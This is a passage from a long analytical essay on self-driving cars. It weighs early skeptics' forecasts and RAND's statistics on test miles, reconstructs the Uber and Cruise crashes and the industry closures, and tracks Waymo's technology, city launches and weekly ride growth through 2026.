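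Pratt saw a related technical problem. He divided driving into perceiving, predicting and planning, and told WardsAuto in 2018 that prediction was "still the great unknown" (*Prediction Missing Link for AVs, Toyota Says*). A human driver guesses that teenagers on a corner may cross against the light, while a woman with a stroller will probably wait. The advances in computer vision that had encouraged the optimists helped a car detect these people, but not predict what they would do.

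Templeton (2017) answered Brooks's social argument in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. He pointed to an early Google car that got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept letting others go first, until Google reprogrammed it to assert its turn. He added that infrared light can show whether a pedestrian is looking at the car, and a band of lights around the body can show people that the car has detected them. Passengers could send video of bullies to the police, who could then ticket anyone who had jumped in front of driverless cars fifty times. Templeton admitted that such enforcement might go too far and drive pedestrians off the streets.

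Neither Brooks nor Templeton had much evidence. Brooks generalized from two parts of one unusually difficult city, and Templeton's best example involved cars negotiating with other cars, which is simpler than negotiating with a crowd.

Brooks's claim that customs vary from place to place was better supported. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, a version of his essay, notes, for example, that pedestrians in parts of New York avoid eye contact to force drivers to yield. A car that has learned to drive in one city may therefore need more work before it can drive in another.

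Brooks also expected the public to be unreasonable about the safety of driverless cars. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and he guessed that even ten deaths a year involving driverless cars might be too many for people to accept. Pratt was still making a milder version of this point in January 2019, when he said society might need considerable time to accept the crashes that were bound to happen (Toyota, 2019).

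### Why test driving can't prove that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles companies would need to give the public evidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate *r* of 0.0000000109 per mile. If a driverless car is as dangerous as a human driver, its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Because *r* is so small, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).

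A clean record is convincing only if a car as dangerous as a human driver would be unlikely to achieve it by luck. For 95 percent confidence, that chance has to be 5 percent or less:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation uses the exact form of the "3/*n*" rule of thumb, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 435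 million miles.

Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety. By the same formula, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 90 percent chance of covering 10 million miles without a death.

Showing that a car is somewhat better than a person takes far longer. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20 percent lower than the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 55 deaths and the car in about 44. But the car's total could easily be six or seven higher or lower by chance, so a test of this length would miss the improvement about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, Kalra and Paddock use this formula, in which *c* is the car's rate:

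*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*r* − *c*))² ≈ 11 billion miles

The 1.645 limits the risk of declaring the car safer when it isn't, and the 0.842 gives the 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles needed. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Less serious events give faster answers because they happen more often, as Kalra and Paddock's own results show:

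| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed with no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to detect a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| Time for the 20 percent test with 100 cars | 500 years | 7.3 years | 3 years |

A company could therefore learn a lot from crashes and injuries within a few years. The comparison has weaknesses, since many minor crashes go unreported, and a car that avoids low-speed bumps won't necessarily avoid the rarer crashes that kill. Still, the comparison makes the RAND result much less discouraging than 11 billion miles alone would.

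The optimists also pointed to simulation. Google was already simulating three million miles a day, and at that rate it would pass 275 million in about three months. Simulated miles can't simply replace real ones in the formula, because a simulator contains only the behavior its engineers put into it. Pratt, who regarded testing as the most important task, wanted to use simulation for situations too dangerous to repeat on a road. He also quoted Brooks's warning that simulations are "doomed to succeed", and said Toyota was checking its simulator against physical tests.

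The RAND calculation shows that a company can't use test driving to prove a low death rate before it releases driverless cars. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but few companies would build that many before they had customers. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot services and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. The calculation doesn't show that driverless cars are unsafe or give a date for them, and it implies a long delay only if regulators require proof of a low death rate before release.

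### Changing the roads to suit the cars

Brooks often compared cars with trains. Trains have rails to guide them and specialists to run them, but in January 2017 he counted only fifteen fully driverless train systems in the United States, most of them in airports and all on tracks completely separate from people and other vehicles. He thought cars would also need changes to their surroundings, such as charging stations that work without a person and a way for police to instruct an empty car.

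Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese technology company Baidu, was optimistic about self-driving cars but also wanted changes to accommodate them. According to Templeton's post, he proposed that construction crews log roadworks before starting them, that police get a more reliable way to direct the cars, and that cities paint clearer lane markings. In 2018, after a reporter asked whether a driverless car could cope with someone on a pogo stick, he went further and suggested asking pedestrians to be "lawful and considerate".

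Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, ridiculed the idea that everyone else should change their behavior to accommodate self-driving cars, when the companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths. He wrote that if governments could get people to behave better by asking, they should ask drivers to stop driving drunk, which would save thousands of lives at once. In The Outline, the psychologist Gary Marcus drew a broader conclusion from the slipping timetables: "The AI we would really need hasn't yet arrived."

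Brooks's view was closer to Ng's than his mockery suggests. In the comments under the same essay, he wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, which would take decades. He objected that the optimists had promised quick results without mentioning any of this.

Templeton rejected the whole idea. His "first law of robocars" was that developers should never depend on changes to the road. A car that needs special roads can go only where they exist, and its maker has to wait for thousands of local governments to build them, while software improves much faster than cities do. He gave the example of traffic monitoring. The obvious plan was to install sensors along the roads, but drivers' phones running the navigation app Waze did the job instead. Detailed maps could solve many of the problems on Ng's list, and even worn lane markings helped Google's cars, which used the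 cracks and gaps to work out where they were.

### Delay, or a need for different roads

In most of their arguments, the skeptics predicted only a delay. Pratt told Ackerman that Level 5 was possible, and Shladover named a year for it. Brooks predicted public anger but, in the same essay, called the end of human driving "inevitable". They saw edge cases, the difficulty of checking software and awkward interactions between cars and pedestrians as reasons to expect slow progress and to start in easy places. Such a forecast is wrong if the cars arrive much sooner, or over a much wider area, than the forecaster allowed for.

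Brooks usually worded his argument about changing the roads cautiously. In 2017 he wrote that driverless cars were "likely to require lots of infrastructure changes", which leaves room for a limited service without them. A robotaxi service on unaltered streets, whenever it launched, would refute only the stronger claim that driverless cars could not share ordinary city streets until someone altered them. Years later, Brooks argued that changes to the roads would have brought self-driving cars "much more quickly". Nobody tried that policy, and a successful service on ordinary streets doesn't disprove his claim about it.

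Brooks also suspected in 2017 that a car would need to be as intelligent as a human "to handle all the edge cases appropriately". Like Marcus's remark, this implies that more data and testing would not be enough without a new kind of AI. But human drivers don't meet that standard either, and a taxi company can succeed with a car that handles most edge cases and gets help with the rest.

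## Crashes, closures and new dates, 2018 to 2024

Uber, Lyft, Ford, Apple and General Motors all closed or sold their driverless-car projects between 2020 and 2024. The industry's troubles had begun in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The companies gave up for different reasons, and the skeptics had foreseen only some of those reasons.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

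On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was driving through Tempe at about 44 miles an hour, with a safety driver behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

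| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
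| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so each time it treated the woman as a new object with no record of having moved. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

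The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. Its radar first picked her up about 350 feet away, and within the limits Uber had set on braking, the car needed roughly 135 feet to stop from 44 miles an hour. But the software did not recognize the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. The safety driver was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not warn the driver that the delay had begun. When the second was up, the car sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, since Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

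Uber's system switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on, changing the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that an ordinary driver-assistance feature would probably have saved her life.

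The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the center console, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. When police re-created the scene four nights later, an officer could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. In the fall of 2017, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one so that it could run more cars. Managers seldom checked the videos of drivers, although they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

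Urmson had drawn the same lesson from Google's 2013 trial, in which people stopped watching the road as they came to trust the car. The driver in Tempe had completed that route 73 times with the software in control.

Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, so Uber had left a common situation out of its design. The company fixed the fault fairly quickly. In a simulation, its September 2018 software recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The crash is therefore weak evidence that driving was too hard for computers, and much better evidence that Uber was testing unready software at 45 miles an hour with too little supervision. It does support Pratt's view that predicting what people will do was harder than detecting them.

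Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour, with two employees in each car. A year later it gave up its self-driving unit.

| Company | What it did | When | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Handed its unit to Aurora, Urmson's company, in return for shares | December 2020 | About $2.5 billion spent, by press estimates, plus $400 million invested in Aurora |
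| Lyft | Sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary | April 2021 | Sold for $550 million; expected to save $100 million a year |
| Apple | Canceled a car it had never shown in public | February 2024 | More than $10 billion spent, by press estimates |

Uber and Lyft were both losing money when they sold their self-driving units, and both could still offer rides in other companies' driverless cars. Apple moved many employees from its car project to generative AI, according to press reports.

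### Ford and Argo AI

In 2017 Ford agreed to invest $1 billion in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh startup that was to supply the software for its driverless fleet. Ford expected at the time to bring Level 4 technology "broadly to market by 2021", Just Auto reported. Volkswagen later became an equal partner. In October 2022, with no driverless service on the market, Ford announced it was closing Argo. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion, which pushed it to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. It was also writing off about $500 million in cash, according to MarketBeat (2022). Argo had 2,000 employees, many of whom Ford and Volkswagen planned to hire.

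Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, gave his reasons to investors on Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022). Companies had put an estimated $100 billion into Level 4, he said, and nobody had found a way to make a profit from it at scale. He thought that wide use would require several breakthroughs:

- sensors that were both reliable and cheap
- software that could run on a modest computer without cutting into an electric car's working hours
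- neural networks that could drive more safely than a person in complicated cities

Farley also pointed to costs that better software would not remove. A taxi company would need depots, detailed maps of every area and a large fleet, plus human-driven cars for weather in which the self-driving ones still couldn't work.

Ford had planned for Argo to raise money on the stock market, and Farley said this had become much harder. AutoInformed (2022) reported that Argo's failure to attract new investors had forced Ford's decision. Ford's finance chief, John Lawler, denied that the company was short of money, and it had $32 billion in cash. He said he would rather spend it on driver assistance, which more customers would buy and which would pay off sooner. Both accounts can be true, since Ford could have paid Argo's bills without new investors but didn't think the return was worth the wait.

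When an analyst asked whether Level 4 was now 20 years away, Lawler answered only that a meaningful business was more than five years off. Farley said Ford no longer expected a "sudden aha moment", but he didn't say that the technology would never work. He told Fortune (2022) that Ford "won't necessarily have to create that technology" itself, which suggests he thought Ford could buy it. Volkswagen left because Ford did, according to people familiar with the matter, so the two withdrawals are not independent judgments of Argo's work.

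### Cruise

Cruise got much further than Argo. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services in the state, let robotaxi companies expand without a limit on numbers. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023).

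On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

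Cruise explained in a blog post that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it clears the road, but here the car needed to stay still. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had also tracked the woman and the Nissan and predicted where each would go, but did not account for the possibility that they would hit each other. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with the commission.

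Cruise called the robotaxi's first impact with the woman unavoidable. She landed in its lane less than 0.8 seconds before it reached her, and a human driver typically needs about 1.5 seconds to respond to even an obvious hazard. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and an alert driver might have braked after seeing that collision. The dragging is harder to excuse because the car had already stopped. Unlike the crossing in Tempe, this was an edge case. By Cruise's count, it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

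Cruise's handling of the aftermath did at least as much damage. Its filing includes a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in meetings with the mayor's office, the California DMV and the federal road-safety regulator. They planned to let officials see it in a 45-second video, but poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. In early messages to some regulators, Cruise wrote only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian, according to documents described by Fortune (2024).

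The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the robotaxi touched the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident, and they didn't correct their own incomplete account once they knew more.

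Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. The law firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

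The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days, saying it wanted to "earn public trust". Vogt resigned in November, and the company laid off a large part of its staff in December. By then the utilities commission was threatening to fine Cruise $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up, according to Liedtke (2023) in *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise*.

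GM funded Cruise's robotaxis for another year, then stopped on December 10, 2024, and moved the engineers to driver assistance for private cars. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the service and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. More than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024). GM's announcement did not mention the accident, but the suspension had kept Cruise out of its main market for a year while Waymo continued to expand, so the loss of trust probably weakened the financial case for continuing.

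### Which causes the skeptics had named

The skeptics were most accurate about the technology. Pratt had called prediction the great unknown, and Uber's software could not predict where a woman with a bicycle was going. Brooks had warned about rare situations that a person would understand at once, and a self-driving car later drove on after running someone over, which few people would do. Farley's 2022 list of missing breakthroughs was consistent with Shladover's 2016 article.

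Shladover, Brooks and Pratt had argued mainly about what the cars would be able to do and had paid much less attention to money. The RAND calculation and Shladover's doubts about checking the software both implied long and expensive testing. But none of the three forecast that car makers would abandon the work because driver assistance offered a quicker return, which was the main reason Ford gave and part of GM's.

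The skeptics' predictions about public trust had mixed results. Brooks and Pratt both expected people to be far less forgiving of machines than of human drivers. Arizona suspended Uber's testing after the death in Tempe, but other companies kept testing there. Three years later, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity remarked that the death had received little news coverage. California likewise punished Cruise but left Waymo's permits in place, and half of its legal case concerned what Cruise had told officials. The skeptics had predicted anger at driverless cars in general, but regulators acted against particular companies. Brooks was more accurate about everyday nuisance. In 2023, robotaxis in San Francisco caused traffic jams and got in the way of emergency crews, as Hiltzik (2024) recounted in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*.

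### Too hard, or too slow for most owners

The closures could mean that driverless taxis were beyond the technology of the time, or that the work was possible but so slow and expensive that most owners would quit before it was finished. In late 2022 an outsider could not easily tell which explanation was right, because either would have led to a string of closures.

They can be distinguished by whether any company that stayed succeeded. Waymo did, at least technically. By the end of 2024 it was carrying paying passengers without safety drivers in several cities. GM's complaint about competition also suggests the technology can work, because a company doesn't lose a market to rivals whose product can't work. On this view, Farley's belief that Ford could leave the invention to others was also reasonable.

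Money alone doesn't explain which companies lasted. Apple was one of the richest companies in the world and spent about as much as GM, but never put a driverless car into service. Ford quit even though it had the cash to continue. Alphabet, unlike them, was willing to fund years of heavy losses at Waymo, whose service already worked in a few places. In January 2024 Hiltzik called Waymo a "money pit" for its owner.

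One company's survival doesn't show that the others would have succeeded with more patience, or that the business is profitable. Argo might have spent another $5 billion and still failed. Brooks argued in 2026 that only Waymo and Zoox still mattered in the United States, and that if both failed, the whole effort there would "grind to a halt". The industry's future therefore depended heavily on whether their parent companies, Alphabet and Amazon, kept funding them.

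### How people revised their forecasts

Urmson had become much more cautious by 2019. His company, Aurora, still missed its dates, but by much less than the industry had missed its earlier ones. In 2021 Aurora planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023. It postponed the launch to the end of 2024 and then to April 2025, when the trucks began running in Texas. Urmson had changed the product as well as the date, since trucks on a fixed freeway route have a much narrower operating domain than a family car.

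The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had expected self-driving cars to be commonplace by 2020. In a 2021 post on Computational Complexity, he wrote that "we are mostly there", but raised the same problems with pedestrians that Brooks had described in 2017. He still thought the cars would come, but gradually.

The Australian economist John Quiggin admitted his mistake more fully in December 2021. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021), he called his earlier enthusiasm "massively premature" and tried to work out why he had been wrong. He had argued for years that computing was advancing rapidly while transport stood still. When self-driving cars succeeded in desert trials, he concluded that progress in computing had finally reached transport, although this success solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also wanted self-driving cars because he disliked driving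 and was nearing the age when many people have to give it up. And he tended to defend a position once he had taken it, even though many of his readers had told him he was wrong.

His first mistake resembles that of many executives, who took a good demonstration as a sign that most of the work was done. His wish for the cars also matters. He had no shares to promote and no engineers to recruit, so his error shows that a forecaster can be too optimistic without a financial incentive.

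Some of the readers who replied to him were too pessimistic. One wrote that companies tested their cars only on the wide, clear streets of Silicon Valley and Phoenix, and never in the slush of Pittsburgh or Chicago. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh for years, though not in heavy snow. Another said self-driving cars wouldn't happen because the AI of the day was "a crock". Waymo had by then been running a public service without safety drivers near Phoenix for more than a year. The most accurate reader thought that new technology passes through promise and disappointment, then turns out to have arrived in a slightly different form than people expected.

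Confidence was still low in January 2024, three months after Cruise lost its permits. Hiltzik wrote that the removal of robotaxis from the streets had "ultimately validated" the skeptics. He cited Brooks, who had taken almost 40 Cruise rides in 2023. During one ride, the car froze in an intersection in front of an oncoming vehicle, whose driver slowed down in time. Brooks concluded that no self-driving cars had been deployed. That was true only under his strict definition, which excludes cars that receive remote help. Cruise's failures also did not represent the whole industry, since Waymo was still carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

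## How driverless taxi services grew, 2020 to 2026

On October 8, 2020, Waymo began letting the public in the suburbs of Phoenix hail cars with nobody at the wheel. In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a small Google prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo started carrying selected riders around Phoenix in 2017. Earlier in 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of its rides were driverless, and those passengers had signed confidentiality agreements, according to Waymo (2020).

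Waymo's public driverless service in Arizona began with just over 300 minivans in an area of about 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. Waymo planned to bring back safety drivers for some rides as it expanded the area. Six years later it was adding territory much faster and without safety drivers. In October 2026 it announced nearly 250 more square miles within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

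### What made expansion possible

Waymo has described the technology behind its growth in a series of posts. The posts list many improvements but don't show how much each one contributed.

The cars still combine cameras, lidar and radar, as Google's did in 2015. Cameras read signs and the colors of traffic lights, lidar measures the shape and distance of objects, and radar tracks their speed, even in rain and fog. The newest version has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Waymo (2024). The previous version had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo (2026) says it needs fewer cameras because the new ones have a higher resolution, and that lidar has become cheaper as ordinary car makers have started to use it. The company designed this version for mass production and for cities with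 harsh winters. In 2022, Ford's Jim Farley had named cheap, reliable sensors as one of the breakthroughs the industry still lacked.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company's record makes it "clear" that cameras alone are not enough. The record shows that cameras combined with lidar and radar work, but it can't prove that cameras alone are not enough, because all those miles came from cars with all three. Tesla's taxis, which rely on cameras, are a more direct test of whether lidar and radar are necessary.

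Waymo also still makes a detailed map of each city before it starts a service there. The car compares the map with what its sensors detect. Because the map already shows where the lanes and signals are, the car's computer can devote more of its processing to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map also helps when visibility is poor.

The software has changed more than the sensors. In the early years, engineers built separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and then had to make them all work together. Waymo has replaced many of these with a few large neural networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the system gets from sensor data to a decision:

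1. One network combines the camera, lidar and radar data over time and works out what is around the car.
2. A second, slower network interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane beside it may be clear, but this network can signal that the car should turn around.
3. A third network uses both results to predict what other people on the road will do and to propose a path for the car.
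4. Separate software checks the path against the laws of physics and the traffic rules, and can block it.

The full networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

Pratt had called prediction "the great unknown", and prediction failed in Tempe partly because Uber's software relied on its label for the woman, which kept changing. Waymo's first network passes on a much more detailed description of the scene than a label, and it accounts for how the scene has changed. Even if the software can't classify an object as a vehicle or a bicycle, it should therefore still be able to detect that the object is crossing the road.

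Some of Waymo's competitors use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo thinks this is too risky because nobody can easily check the network's reasoning before the car acts. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," said Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He added that a car can't reload and try again the way a chatbot user can.

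### Simulation and driverless miles

Simulators have improved too. A simple one replays a recorded drive, but the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the software does. In Waymo's simulator, the other cars react to what the software does, such as swerving to avoid a car that cuts across three lanes, so the software can learn by trial and error. Another AI system, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches real and simulated drives for mistakes. Engineers use those mistakes to retrain the software, then test the new version in simulation before they release it.

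Since early 2026 Waymo has also been able to generate scenes that its cars have never encountered. It adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos, to produce camera images and lidar data. Waymo (2026) shows simulated drives past a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day by typing a description, and convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would have recorded.

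This partly overcomes the old objection that a simulator contains only what its engineers thought of. But the simulated people on a realistic street may still not behave like real ones. Waymo writes that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace miles with nobody at the wheel. A safety driver, for instance, may take over just before an informative mistake, so the company never finds out what the car would have done.

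Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. A company that still relies on safety drivers can't collect this kind of data, and its cars must already be fairly safe before it can remove them. This makes Waymo's advantage hard to copy.

### How Waymo opens a new city

Waymo could not have expanded quickly if every city had needed its own software. In 2022 it said it was building software that would carry over from one place to another, so that engineers could focus on local differences. Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022) mentions snow in New York, lifelike mannequins in the Los Angeles fashion district and the "Pittsburgh left", the local custom of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

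By late 2025 the company had a standard procedure, which Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) outlines and later announcements fill in:

1. Waymo maps the streets and tests its cars there.
2. It compares their driving with an established baseline and looks for anything unusual about the city.
3. Engineers adjust the software if necessary, and test it on the road and in simulation.
4. The cars start driving without safety drivers, but carry only employees and their guests.
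5. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
6. It opens the service to anyone with the app.
7. It adds airports and freeways after separate driverless tests.

Meanwhile, staff meet local officials and train police officers and firefighters to deal with an empty car. This training is part of the answer to a question Brooks asked in 2017 about how a police officer would direct such a car.

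| City | Driverless with employees | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
| San Antonio | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |

Waymo took about six months to expand its Dallas service from invited riders to everyone, and nearly 150,000 people rode in that time, according to its *From the road* (2026). The same expansion took six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. Waymo admitted its first public riders in Denver on the same day as in those two cities, but its October 14 announcement did not include Denver among the cities it was opening to everyone. Dozens of cars had carried employees around Denver for more than a month before the launch there, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

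The whole process can take only a few months, but it takes much longer in cities or states without rules for robotaxis, according to a Bloomberg interview with Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana (Claims Journal, 2026). In New York City, for example, Waymo had permission to test with a person at the wheel, but there were no rules for a driverless service. A lack of rules can delay a launch even if the software is ready.

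Waymo's service still has limits after it opens. Storms stopped its cars in the Bay Area for about two days in November 2026, and the company took its cars off freeways twice that year.

### Weekly rides

Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in early 2023 and 200,000 in early 2025, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Human Progress. That is a doubling every five and a half months. The figures since May 2024 make it possible to see how the pace changed. If the number of rides grows from *a* to *b* in *t* months, the doubling time is:

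*t* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*)

For instance, the number rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to 450,000 in December, a doubling time of about nine months (8 × 0.693 / 0.588).

| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the previous figure | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
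| December 2025 | 450,000 | 9 months | 25,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 20 months | 17,000 |

The two 2024 figures come from Mathews (2024), *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*. The December 2025 figure comes from McKanna (2025), *Waymo Robotaxi Surges to 450,000 Weekly Paid Rides*. The April 2025 and March 2026 figures come from Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

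The last doubling time is the least reliable. The weekly ride counts are round numbers that Waymo or others published when the service passed a milestone, and in February 2026 Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* gave only "more than 400,000", which is below the December figure. Without the December figure, weekly rides doubled in the 11 months to March 2026, which is still much slower than in 2024. As a rough check, Waymo's total of 15 million rides in 2025 averages 288,000 a week, which is roughly consistent with growth from somewhat under 200,000 to somewhat over 400,000 during the year.

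The doubling time lengthened mainly because the service had become larger. Waymo's weekly ride count rose by 17,000 to 25,000 each month throughout the period, so growth was closer to linear than exponential. Extending the 2024 doubling rate would have given a forecast of more than six million rides a week by March 2026.

Waymo has not published a higher figure since. In November 2026 it still reported "more than half a million" trips a week, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

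### What California's records add

California requires robotaxi companies to report their trips, so its records are more exact than the milestones. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was the most Waymo had recorded there, and 50 percent more than in September 2025. At that growth rate, rides double in a little over 20 months.

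Weekly rides in California grew unevenly over the year. They reached about 330,000 in April, fell to 315,000 in June and averaged 288,000 in July and August, then rose 24 percent in September. Hubbard points out that the weak months coincided with a pause in freeway rides, and that freeway access returned gradually from the end of July. The September record was only 8 percent above the April peak, so most of the year's growth in California had come before the spring.

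California also accounts for most of Waymo's business. If the company gave 500,000 to 700,000 rides a week nationally in September, 50 to 70 percent of them were in California. Waymo's many new cities elsewhere had therefore added fewer passengers than one might expect from their number.

### Cities, cars and share of the market

Waymo operated in three metropolitan areas at the start of 2025 (Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles) and in ten by March 2026. In July it served 11 cities, according to a list in Quartz (2026). It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) put the new total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. By the end of October it served 15 cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

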